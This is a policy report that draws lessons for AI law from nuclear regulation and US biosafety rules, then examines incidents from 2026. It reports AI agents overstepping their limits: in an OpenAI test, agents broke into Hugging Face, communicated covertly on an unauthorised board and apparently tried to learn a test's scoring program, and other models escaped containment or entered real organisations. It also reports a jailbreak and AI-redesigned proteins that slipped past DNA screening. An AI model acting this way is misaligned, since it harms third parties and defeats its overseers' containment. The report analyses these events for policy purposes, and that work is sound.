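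According to ENR's *NRC Japan Task Force Calls for Nuclear Plant Upgrades*, the industry's trade association objected that the review cited little data from the accident to support many of its proposals. The reviewers acknowledged that much of the information from Japan was missing or unreliable. These gaps were a good reason for caution about particular repairs, but the patchwork in the NRC's own rules was visible without data from Japan.

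The commissioners dealt with the most urgent work first, and the first recommendation on the list waited more than two years. Their staff then proposed three smaller changes: a new category for events beyond the design basis, a clearer policy on defence in depth, and closer attention to voluntary measures. The staff expected only "modest safety enhancements" from these changes (NRC, 2014). In May 2014 the Commission deferred the first two so that staff could consider them in a wider review of how it managed risk. Macfarlane supported the new category but worried that it would apply only to future rules and leave existing plants' shortcomings in place.

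In the wider review, NRC staff said that existing policies already amounted to such a framework. An NRC meeting summary records that staff gave the Commission the option of continuing with no "wholesale revision", among others. The Commission never adopted the single framework that the reviewers had wanted for existing plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* (2015) reports that the Commission also refused that year to require plans for handling a core meltdown, so the NRC could not penalise an owner whose plan was poor.

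Commissioner Kristine Svinicki voted against all three of the smaller changes, and she had a reasonable case. The NRC had spent three years requiring specific improvements, including equipment for a long loss of electrical power. Its staff agreed that the existing approach was successful and kept the public safe. She thought rewriting the whole framework would take people away from more useful work.

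The specific fixes were worth making, and they reached plants sooner than a new framework could have. But the larger reform was easy to postpone because no particular plant depended on it. If legislators correct specific AI failures first and leave a general system for later, each correction may make the general system seem less urgent.

### Changing the rules for existing plants

A company that builds a reactor needs to know that the rules won't change every year, and the NRC's backfit rule gives it some protection. Before imposing a new requirement on an existing plant, the agency must normally show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. It doesn't have to weigh the cost if the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, or if the plant is breaking a rule that already applies.

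Suppose a $20 million upgrade would lower the yearly chance of core damage from 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, and the plant will run for another 20 years. The upgrade would prevent 0.0006 accidents on average. If an accident would cost $100 billion, the expected benefit is $60 million and the NRC can justify the change. If an accident would cost $10 billion, the expected benefit is $6 million, which is less than the upgrade costs. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether the agency counts abandoned towns and lost business as well as deaths.

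The backfit rule can preserve old standards for a long time. In one proposal, NRC staff described a 2009 standard for safety systems as a considerable improvement on the 1991 version, but let existing designs keep the older one to avoid a conflict with the rule. Owners who chose to replace their safety systems would have to meet the newer standard, which could give them a reason to keep the old equipment.

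The exception for adequate protection lets the NRC act without such a calculation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required plants to be able to cope with large fires and explosions. It did so by raising the level of protection it considered adequate, even though it knew of no immediate threat to any plant.

An AI law with a similar backfit rule would need a similar exception. Nobody can say with confidence that an AI safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, so a regulator who had to prove such a reduction would usually fail. Without any backfit rule, though, a developer might have to rebuild a product each time officials changed their minds. A law could let the regulator order urgent changes immediately but require it to justify them within a few months.

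### Can compute work like enriched uranium?

Weapons safeguards, unlike reactor safety rules, are meant to detect a government that secretly diverts nuclear material to make a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check countries' records by weighing the material, taking samples and measuring its radiation.

Nuclear regulation bases two of its thresholds on physical quantities. The first is enrichment, the share of uranium atoms that are uranium-235, the kind that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. Weapons designers usually want about 90 percent.

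Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it reaches the 20 percent line. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, an enrichment plant has to remove about 965 of the other atoms to reach 20 percent, and only about 27 more to reach 90 percent.

The second threshold is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics argue that a skilled designer could build one with less, so even these figures depend partly on the designer's knowledge.

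Training compute resembles enriched uranium in some ways. Both are inputs that a regulator can measure before anyone causes harm, and producing large amounts of either takes large, expensive facilities. The regulatory thresholds for both also exempt most ordinary users.

However, physics keeps the amount of uranium needed for a bomb within fairly narrow limits, while better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they halve it every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over three years. A threshold correctly set at 10^26 today would then be ten times too high.

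Verification is also harder for AI. An inspector can test a uranium sample without trusting its owner, but can't tell from a finished model how much compute went into it and has to rely on the developer's records. Inspectors can count the chips, but counting them doesn't show what they computed. Stealing 25 kilograms of uranium reduces the owner's stock by that amount, while copying a model's weights leaves the original in place.

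Kierans and colleagues accept the criticism that nuclear weapons have clear physical constraints that AI lacks. They compare AI with nuclear power stations instead, because both could cause accidents that cost more than any company could pay.

### Nuclear engineers know more about their machines

The comparison with nuclear power stations has the same problem as the one with aircraft, because failure rates are known for valves and other power station parts but not for AI models. A nuclear-style risk number for AI could look precise but be based mostly on guesses.

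Nuclear regulators didn't always have good estimates of accident probability either. They licensed reactors under design-basis rules well before the Reactor Safety Study, and in 1979 the NRC's advisers still expected engineering judgement to be the main or only basis for many decisions. Governments can therefore set limits without first calculating the probability of a catastrophe.

But those early limits did rest on physics. Designers could plan for the worst possible pipe break by assuming that the largest pipe in the plant would burst. AI developers can't identify the worst possible jailbreak. Kierans and colleagues think that better lists of AI hazards will make it easier to adopt safety cases like the nuclear industry's. Safety cases would at least make developers state their assumptions, but they wouldn't provide the missing failure rates.

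### The cost of caution

Critics also charge that heavy regulation made American nuclear plants slow and expensive to build. Regulation is only one possible cause, since interest rates, poor management and changing designs also affect a plant's cost. But the NRC has made some costly mistakes. It imposed requirements after Three Mile Island that it later withdrew, and Svinicki complained in 2014 that the agency's cost estimates for several rules had been too low "by orders of magnitude".

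Higher costs can also lead to deaths if a power company burns coal instead. In 1980 the NRC's advisers cited an estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large plant produces in a little over a year. Their goal for nuclear power was fewer than two cancer deaths for the same amount of electricity. If the estimate was right, a rule that led a company to build a coal plant instead of a reactor that met the goal would have caused at least eight extra deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours.

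## What does biosafety show about listing dangers by name?

American legislators first tried to control dangerous microbes by telling officials to list them. A list is simple to apply, because an inspector can establish that a vial contains plague without estimating how likely anyone is to misuse it. But a list covers only the dangers its writers knew about, and over thirty years US research policy has moved from naming microbes towards describing what an experiment might do to them.

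### A mail order and four letters

Select agents are microbes and toxins that the US government has listed because they could severely threaten the health of people, animals or plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly oversee them.

The select agent list grew out of a 1995 purchase, when Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist and former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail order. The Federal Select Agent Program's *History of FSAP* (2023) explains that laboratories sending human pathogens within the country did not then have to register or report the transfer, and had few safety requirements. Harris had lied about why he wanted the vials, so prosecutors could convict him of fraud. An earlier law made it a crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, but the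 National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) notes that prosecutors had to prove that the owner's intentions were not peaceful.

Congress responded in 1996 with a section of a counter-terrorism law that required the health department to list dangerous agents, register the laboratories that handled them and control transfers. The wider law followed the Oklahoma City bombing, according to the CDC, but this section dealt with the gap Harris had used.

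The 1996 rules mainly covered transfers, so a laboratory that kept an agent without shipping it had few obligations. In autumn 2001, someone mailed four letters containing anthrax. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died, and decontaminating the offices cost more than $23 million, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. In 2002 Congress extended control to possession and use. The CDC's *About the Federal Select Agent Program* describes the result as authority over who may have these agents, where they keep them and how they handle them.

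The list gives everyone involved unusual certainty. A laboratory manager can check a freezer's contents against it before ordering anything. According to a Federal Select Agent Program leaflet, only 230 organisations had registered by 2024, more than a third of them academic, so inspectors know where to go. Prosecutors can build a case on what the substance is and whether its owner had registered, which is much easier than proving what the owner meant to do with it. Biologists who work on unlisted microbes can ignore the scheme.

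An AI law could borrow from the select agent rules by listing forbidden outputs, such as working instructions for producing each agent. Testers could ask a model for every item, and a court could compare its answers with the list. This seems worth doing for known weapons. But the select agent rules control physical objects that somebody has to store, whereas anyone can copy a page of instructions. A regulator couldn't register everyone who holds a copy, so the AI law would have to stop the model from producing the text.

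### What the names leave out

No list can include a virus that nobody has discovered or made yet. A list of names also misses a previously harmless microbe that a researcher has given a dangerous new property, because its name stays the same.

In 2004 a National Academies committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink proposed a different approach, identifying seven "experiments of concern" by their results: making a vaccine ineffective, making a microbe resistant to treatment, making it more harmful, helping it spread, letting it infect new species, helping it evade detection, or making it easier to use as a weapon. The committee was anticipating what biologists would soon be able to do.

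Governments since then have reacted sometimes to accidents and attacks and sometimes to predictions:

| Date | Step | What it covers | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Select agent list | Transfers of named agents | Incident: the plague order |
| 2001–2002 | Stronger criminal law and wider select agent rules | Possession and use of named agents as well | Incident: the anthrax letters |
| 2004 | Fink report | Seven kinds of experiment, with any microbe | Foreseen capability |
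| 2012 | Policy on dual-use research | Named agents combined with named effects | Foreseen capability: bird flu experiments |
| 2014 | Funding pause | Experiments that could make three kinds of virus more dangerous | Incidents: laboratory accidents |
| 2017 | Guidance on potential pandemic pathogens | Creation of pathogens likely to be very contagious and very harmful | Foreseen capability, after the pause |
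| 2024 | Revised policy | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | A pandemic of disputed origin, and foreseen capability |
| 2025–2026 | Executive order and new policy | Seven outcomes, with any biological agent | Past incidents, including the government's view of how COVID-19 began |

Before 2014, Congress responded to each incident by tightening controls on named agents, while the idea of regulating effects came from people thinking about what might happen next. The plague order revealed a gap in the control of plague, and legislators filled it. Nothing about the case would have prompted them to ask what a biologist could do to an unlisted virus. Legislators who list AI outputs after each scandal are likely to write the same kind of law, one that covers the last failure but not a new one.

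### Names and effects together

The 2012 policy dealt with "dual-use" research, meaning legitimate science that someone could also use to cause harm. It required a review only if a project used one of 15 named agents and could be expected to produce one of seven named effects.

The policy followed an argument about bird flu research. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Nobody had fallen ill, but the work raised the possibility of a virus that could spread between people. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers in the field voluntarily paused this work to allow time for debate, and that the US government published two further policy documents soon after they resumed in 2013.

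Requiring both a name and an effect kept the number of reviews down, and researchers could usually tell whether they needed one. But it kept the main weakness of the original list, because someone who gave an unlisted virus the same ability to spread would not have needed a review. An AI rule with a similar double test might forbid instructions for making a *listed* virus *more contagious*. A model could comply with that rule and still explain how to do the same to an unlisted virus.

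The 2014 accidents also showed that listing an agent does not ensure that people handle it safely or even remember they have it. A CDC laboratory may have exposed its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Both agents were on the list. That October the government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The accidents had not come from such experiments, but they made it harder to argue that an enhanced virus would never escape from a good laboratory.

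The 2017 guidance allowed this kind of research to receive funding again after a special review. The review covered only pathogens likely to be both highly contagious and highly harmful, but COVID-19 soon showed that a virus with a low fatality rate can kill many people if it spreads widely enough. A virus that infects 1,000 people and kills half of them causes 500 deaths, while one that infects a billion and kills 1 in 200 causes 5 million. For this reason, the government's biosecurity advisers proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). They had started their reforms in January 2020 but paused them to concentrate on pandemic-related research (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023).

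An AI threshold based on the harm from a single answer could repeat this mistake. A model can give ten million answers that each help a fraudster steal $100, though any one of them looks trivial beside an answer about a bioweapon.

### The policy that replaced the list

The White House published a broader policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes it to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, and says it was narrower than one proposed the year before. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quote him calling it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance.

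Institutions spent a year preparing for the policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) justified the order partly by claiming that laboratory accidents had probably caused COVID-19. Others think the evidence points to an animal origin, but the concern about future laboratory accidents doesn't depend on how COVID-19 began.

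The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Under it, a researcher working with any biological agent has to consider seven outcomes, including making the agent more harmful, helping it spread, weakening immunity or vaccines, and re-creating an extinct pathogen. To count as high-risk, the research must also be capable of serious harm to society, such as an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system can't function.

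Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks such an outcome or has a "substantial risk" of causing it. If the outcome is only a possibility, a single independent board reviews the project, normally within 90 days. An agency can fund the project if the board finds that it falls outside the ban. Researchers have to state in writing whether their work is covered, and the board can audit up to a quarter of the statements that work isn't covered.

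The government calls this a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one, but in a sense it has written another list, this time of effects. The molecular biologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out that most of the seven categories appeared in the Fink report 22 years earlier. Biologists have discovered and made many new things since 2004, yet the descriptions of what could go wrong have needed only modest changes. A list of harmful effects from AI might last equally well. For example, the entry "helps someone break into a computer" will still make sense after programmers have replaced all the software that a more specific rule could name.

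A footnote in the policy also covers mirror organisms by name, since there might otherwise be doubt about whether the policy applies to them. These are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and some scientists fear that they could threaten every living thing.

The select agent rules remain in force alongside the policy. The policy's practical effect is less settled, because the government set two different deadlines for agencies to issue guidance, mid-November and mid-January 2027. Work that NIH had already paused stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. NIH had apparently not done so by early December.

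### Does a broad rule frighten people away from useful work?

Many scientists think the new policy is too vague. Lipsitch, who liked the 2024 version, told *Science* that agencies could apply this one in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the government intends to discourage all infectious-disease research.

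The pauses that followed the 2025 order partly support their complaint. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the government suspended 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

The risk of a penalty can deter researchers even if no project is suspended. Suppose a laboratory receives $1 million a year in federal life sciences funding, and its head sees a 2 percent chance that officials will later decide an $80,000 experiment broke the rules. The penalty can include losing that funding for five years, a total of $5 million. The expected loss is therefore $100,000, so the sensible choice is to drop the experiment, even though it is 98 percent likely to be allowed. The policy adds to the deterrent by allowing the penalty for failing to recognise unexpected dangerous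 results, as well as for hiding them.

The wording of the federal policy on gain-of-function research gives institutions little help in applying it. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) advises them that they will need a defensible way to distinguish a "substantial risk", which leads to a ban, from a mere possibility, which leads to a review. The government also rules out dangerous research "in any circumstance" at the start of the policy, but adds in a footnote that potential benefits for medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm. Two careful committees could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same vaccine study.

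Lawfare's *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations* raised a similar objection to earlier proposals from the government's civilian advisers, warning that some of the work scientists avoided could be crucial. Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, made a more general point about the new policy in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. He said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could "detect, prevent, and treat illness".

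Wain-Hobson replies that no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do, so somebody has to judge the doubtful cases. He therefore welcomes the separate review of work that might produce a dangerous result. The policy's definitions also offer some protection, since research counts as potentially harmful only if experts would expect the harm with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

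The reply is right about the limits of lists, but its approach depends on a board that works quickly and explains its decisions. The tuberculosis projects stopped before any such board existed, and a board might allow many of them to resume. If it publishes enough of its reasoning, researchers will gradually learn which research is allowed. The policy requires an annual public report on the board's recommendations, though the board may leave out sensitive details.

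AI developers would respond to a vague rule much as the laboratory head does. If a law forbade any output that "could help make a pathogen more dangerous", the legally safest product to sell would be a model that refused most questions about viruses. OpenAI's models already refuse some harmless biology requests without such a law. Legislators could reduce the problem by describing the forbidden effect, naming examples of what is allowed and what is forbidden, and giving developers a way to get a quick ruling on cases the examples don't cover.

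They would also have to match the rule to the penalty. The select agent rules apply to everyone, and breaking them can be a crime. The research policy binds only institutions that take federal money, and the government admits it needs new legislation to stop privately funded work. This gap already existed in 2022, when officials at Boston University said that a disputed study there had no federal funding and so fell outside the rules of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

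Extending the policy's wording to everyone would be hard, because people need to know in advance what could send them to prison. A broad description of effects is better suited to deciding which work needs review before it starts. For AI, that would mean reserving criminal penalties for outputs that legislators can name precisely, and using effects to decide which models need testing before release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's capability thresholds for biology already describe effects, including help with weapons that don't exist yet.

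### When AI redesigns something on the list

Companies that make DNA to order also rely on knowledge of named dangers. When a customer sends a genetic sequence, screening software checks whether it resembles the code for a known protein of concern, such as a toxin. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether this screening would still work on proteins redesigned with freely available AI design software. The AI produced versions of dangerous proteins that might do the same thing as the originals but had different sequences, and the screening software missed thousands of them.

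The researchers foresaw the weakness before anyone had used it in an attack, and they worked with the screening providers to correct it before publishing. In a second trial, the corrected tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. All the sequences were computer predictions, so it isn't clear how many would have worked as real proteins. The true danger could be well below what the first result suggests, and the 3 percent the corrected tools missed may include some harmless designs.

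This is a good result for a patch, and it shows that a list can cover more than exact matches. The improved tools detect many relatives of a known danger, but they still need a known danger to start from. An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre said the next problem is predicting harmful proteins that someone might create in future, by accident or on purpose.

A filter on an AI model's answers has the same two problems. If it looks for the names of select agents, a user can describe an agent without naming it, though a better filter can catch the description. It is much harder to recognise instructions for a weapon that has no name or known relative, and developers would have no examples to test the filter on.

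For now, US policy does not restrict most of this design work. The 2026 research policy applies once someone proposes to make or modify a biological agent, even if the design came from a computer. It does not prohibit work that stays on the computer, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group from several agencies will monitor developments in AI and biology instead. In 2022, government advisers were already considering software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

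There is a reasonable case for waiting, since the same software helps scientists design medicines, and a design can't infect anyone until somebody builds it. But waiting means relying more on the companies that make the DNA to screen their orders. The 2024 federal framework for this screening set requirements only for buyers with federal research funding, and Trump's May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace it too.

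## What happened when governments reacted to single AI failures in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, officials and legislators in Washington reacted to two AI failures within days, whereas American biosafety policy developed over thirty years. In June, the Commerce Department responded to a reported jailbreak with an order that led Anthropic to switch off its best models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and two days later members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down AI systems.

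### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version for approved defenders without Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had told the government about the release several times and that officials hadn't objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other companies' models.

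The next day the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply and received no details of the threat. That evening the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. This was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline, according to Stan (2026), *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

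Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration the company reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every developer the same way. It said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

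The objection is convincing if the government wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, as press accounts suggested. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested up to December 2025, and narrow jailbreaks are easier to find. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls a standard of perfect safeguards unattainable and warns that it might rule out useful frontier models.

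### The government's side

Officials gave a different account. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Another official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access or starting work on a fix.

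In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that the department had not sent the decision to other agencies for review, because a private letter of this kind doesn't require it.

The government hasn't published that evaluation, so most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, an outside security specialist, who thought the government's response was out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask.

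There is still a reasonable case for a short pause. On 12 June officials couldn't know whether a trick that found minor flaws would also work for serious attacks, and Anthropic itself had called the underlying model too dangerous for general release. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the administration, according to Steptoe. The case is weaker for the actual order, which also cut off allied governments and Anthropic's own engineers and lasted 18 days.

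The legal basis was also disputed. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department regularly sends such letters about particular buyers of chips but had never sent one this broad. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, called the legal basis "very shaky" because the law wasn't written for public online services. Four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, whether other models had met it and what Anthropic had to do to end the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

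### What the new classifier fixed

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks harmless requests for help with coding and debugging more often.

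The repair may have made almost no difference to security. Amazon's technique had got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so an attacker didn't need Fable to get that code. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testers examined both the old safeguards, over which the government had ordered the recall, and the new ones, and considered both extremely strong.

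Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for judging jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work they take to use, and how easily others could discover them. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, but it might score high on the third because it needed only a simple request. A jailbreak's overall rating will therefore depend on how much weight each criterion gets, and the first outline has no formula for that.

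### A patch or a capability control?

The order had some features of each:

| | A patch | A capability control | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Fable 5, whose safeguards had failed | Every model above a stated level | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| When it begins | After the failure | Usually before release | Three days after release |
| When it ends | When the jailbreak stops working | When safeguards match the model's ability | After a new classifier and promises of earlier government testing |

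Mythos 5 didn't have Fable's safeguards, so a jailbreak of those safeguards was no reason to restrict it. The government was concerned about what Mythos could do and who could use it. Officials were already unhappy that Anthropic was giving more organisations access, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first.

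That is a capability threshold, but nobody had defined it. A developer couldn't test whether a model was "at Mythos's level", and the official's remark to a reporter had no legal force. The order was therefore both a patch and a capability control, but it lacked the main advantage of each. It didn't specify exactly what the company had to correct, as a good patch would, or let every company know in advance what would trigger it and what safeguards were needed, as a good capability rule would.

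The settlement corrected one jailbreak, and Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, but the rules otherwise remained as unclear as before. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share their models voluntarily. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any inconvenient company.

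Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July that an independent body test frontier models before release. Under his plan, developers would fix jailbreaks found after release through an agreed process. TechCentral points out that the government would keep its export powers and could still act outside that process.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could attack computer systems. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), the models combined flaws in OpenAI's research network with flaws at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached a database there containing solutions to the test.

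The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. It told the public the next day.

METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

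A correction based on the first account of an incident can easily address the wrong cause, which is a reason to investigate before legislating. After the first reports, the obvious correction was to keep test answers somewhere the agents couldn't reach. If METR is right, many of the agents would still have had a reason to attack.

### Which rules already applied?

Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI, so companies answered to state laws and general statutes (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). One of those statutes, the federal law against hacking, mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended a break-in. Hugging Face might have sued for its losses, but that would have compensated it only afterward.

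California's SB 53 already required large developers to report some incidents, but most of its categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, except in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. That duty is more relevant to what went wrong, but it largely lets the company choose its own precautions. The scope of the EU's reporting duty was unclear, according to LawAI's analysis of an earlier OpenAI incident.

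OpenAI's own capability thresholds didn't prevent the break-in either, because they required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had no Critical models at the time.

### One company's repair and a shared cause

OpenAI first promised stronger protections around training and testing. It later paused some training, and Astra passed the test OpenAI had built from the incident. But another model escaped onto the internet in September, so the company's containment still had gaps.

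Other developers had the same problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software published by one of these models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded also happened during tests.

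OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, while Anthropic had configured its tests badly, but both companies gave capable agents a hacking task and relied on barriers that failed. OpenAI's repairs in July couldn't help the organisations that Anthropic's models had already entered. A rule requiring every developer to contain its cybersecurity tests and monitor the agents during them could have helped in both cases, and a regulator wouldn't need to foresee which flaw an agent would find. In this report's terms, that would be a deployment rule extended to use inside the company.

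### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut a system down. Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a company to take any of those four steps, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

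Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) criticizes the bill as a knee-jerk reaction to one incident. The dates don't fit that description well, because the copy of the bill on Rep. Ted Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The Fable suspension is a more likely influence, because Lieu had signed the June letter to Lutnick. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office mentions both cases, complains that the government had to use an export law "awkwardly", and claims that the bill addresses the problems behind both.

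The text doesn't clearly support that claim:

| Condition in the bill | Hugging Face break-in | Fable 5 jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million | Probably met | Probably met |
| The company offers "such technology" to others | Met for Sol, doubtful for the unreleased model | Met |
| The company earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year | Depends on what "such technology" means | Depends on what "such technology" means |
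| A covered incident happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" | Unclear | Not met |

The revenue condition could exempt almost every new model. OpenAI earned nothing from Sol in 2025 because it hadn't released the model yet. If the bill counts each model's revenue separately, Sol could be covered in 2027 at the earliest, months after OpenAI replaced it as its flagship. If the bill counts revenue from all of a company's large systems together, OpenAI would easily qualify. Its unreleased model might then be covered too, because the bill defines a covered system only by its cost and puts the requirement to offer technology to others in the definition of a covered company.

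On the second reading, the outcome depends on the exclusion for testing, which a court could interpret either way. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could reply that the test was still running and that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a term the bill doesn't define.

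The homeland security department couldn't change the bill's testing exclusion by itself. Roll Call reports that the department's cybersecurity agency would decide which incidents the bill covers, but under the bill's text, the agency could revise only the definitions of covered companies and covered technology.

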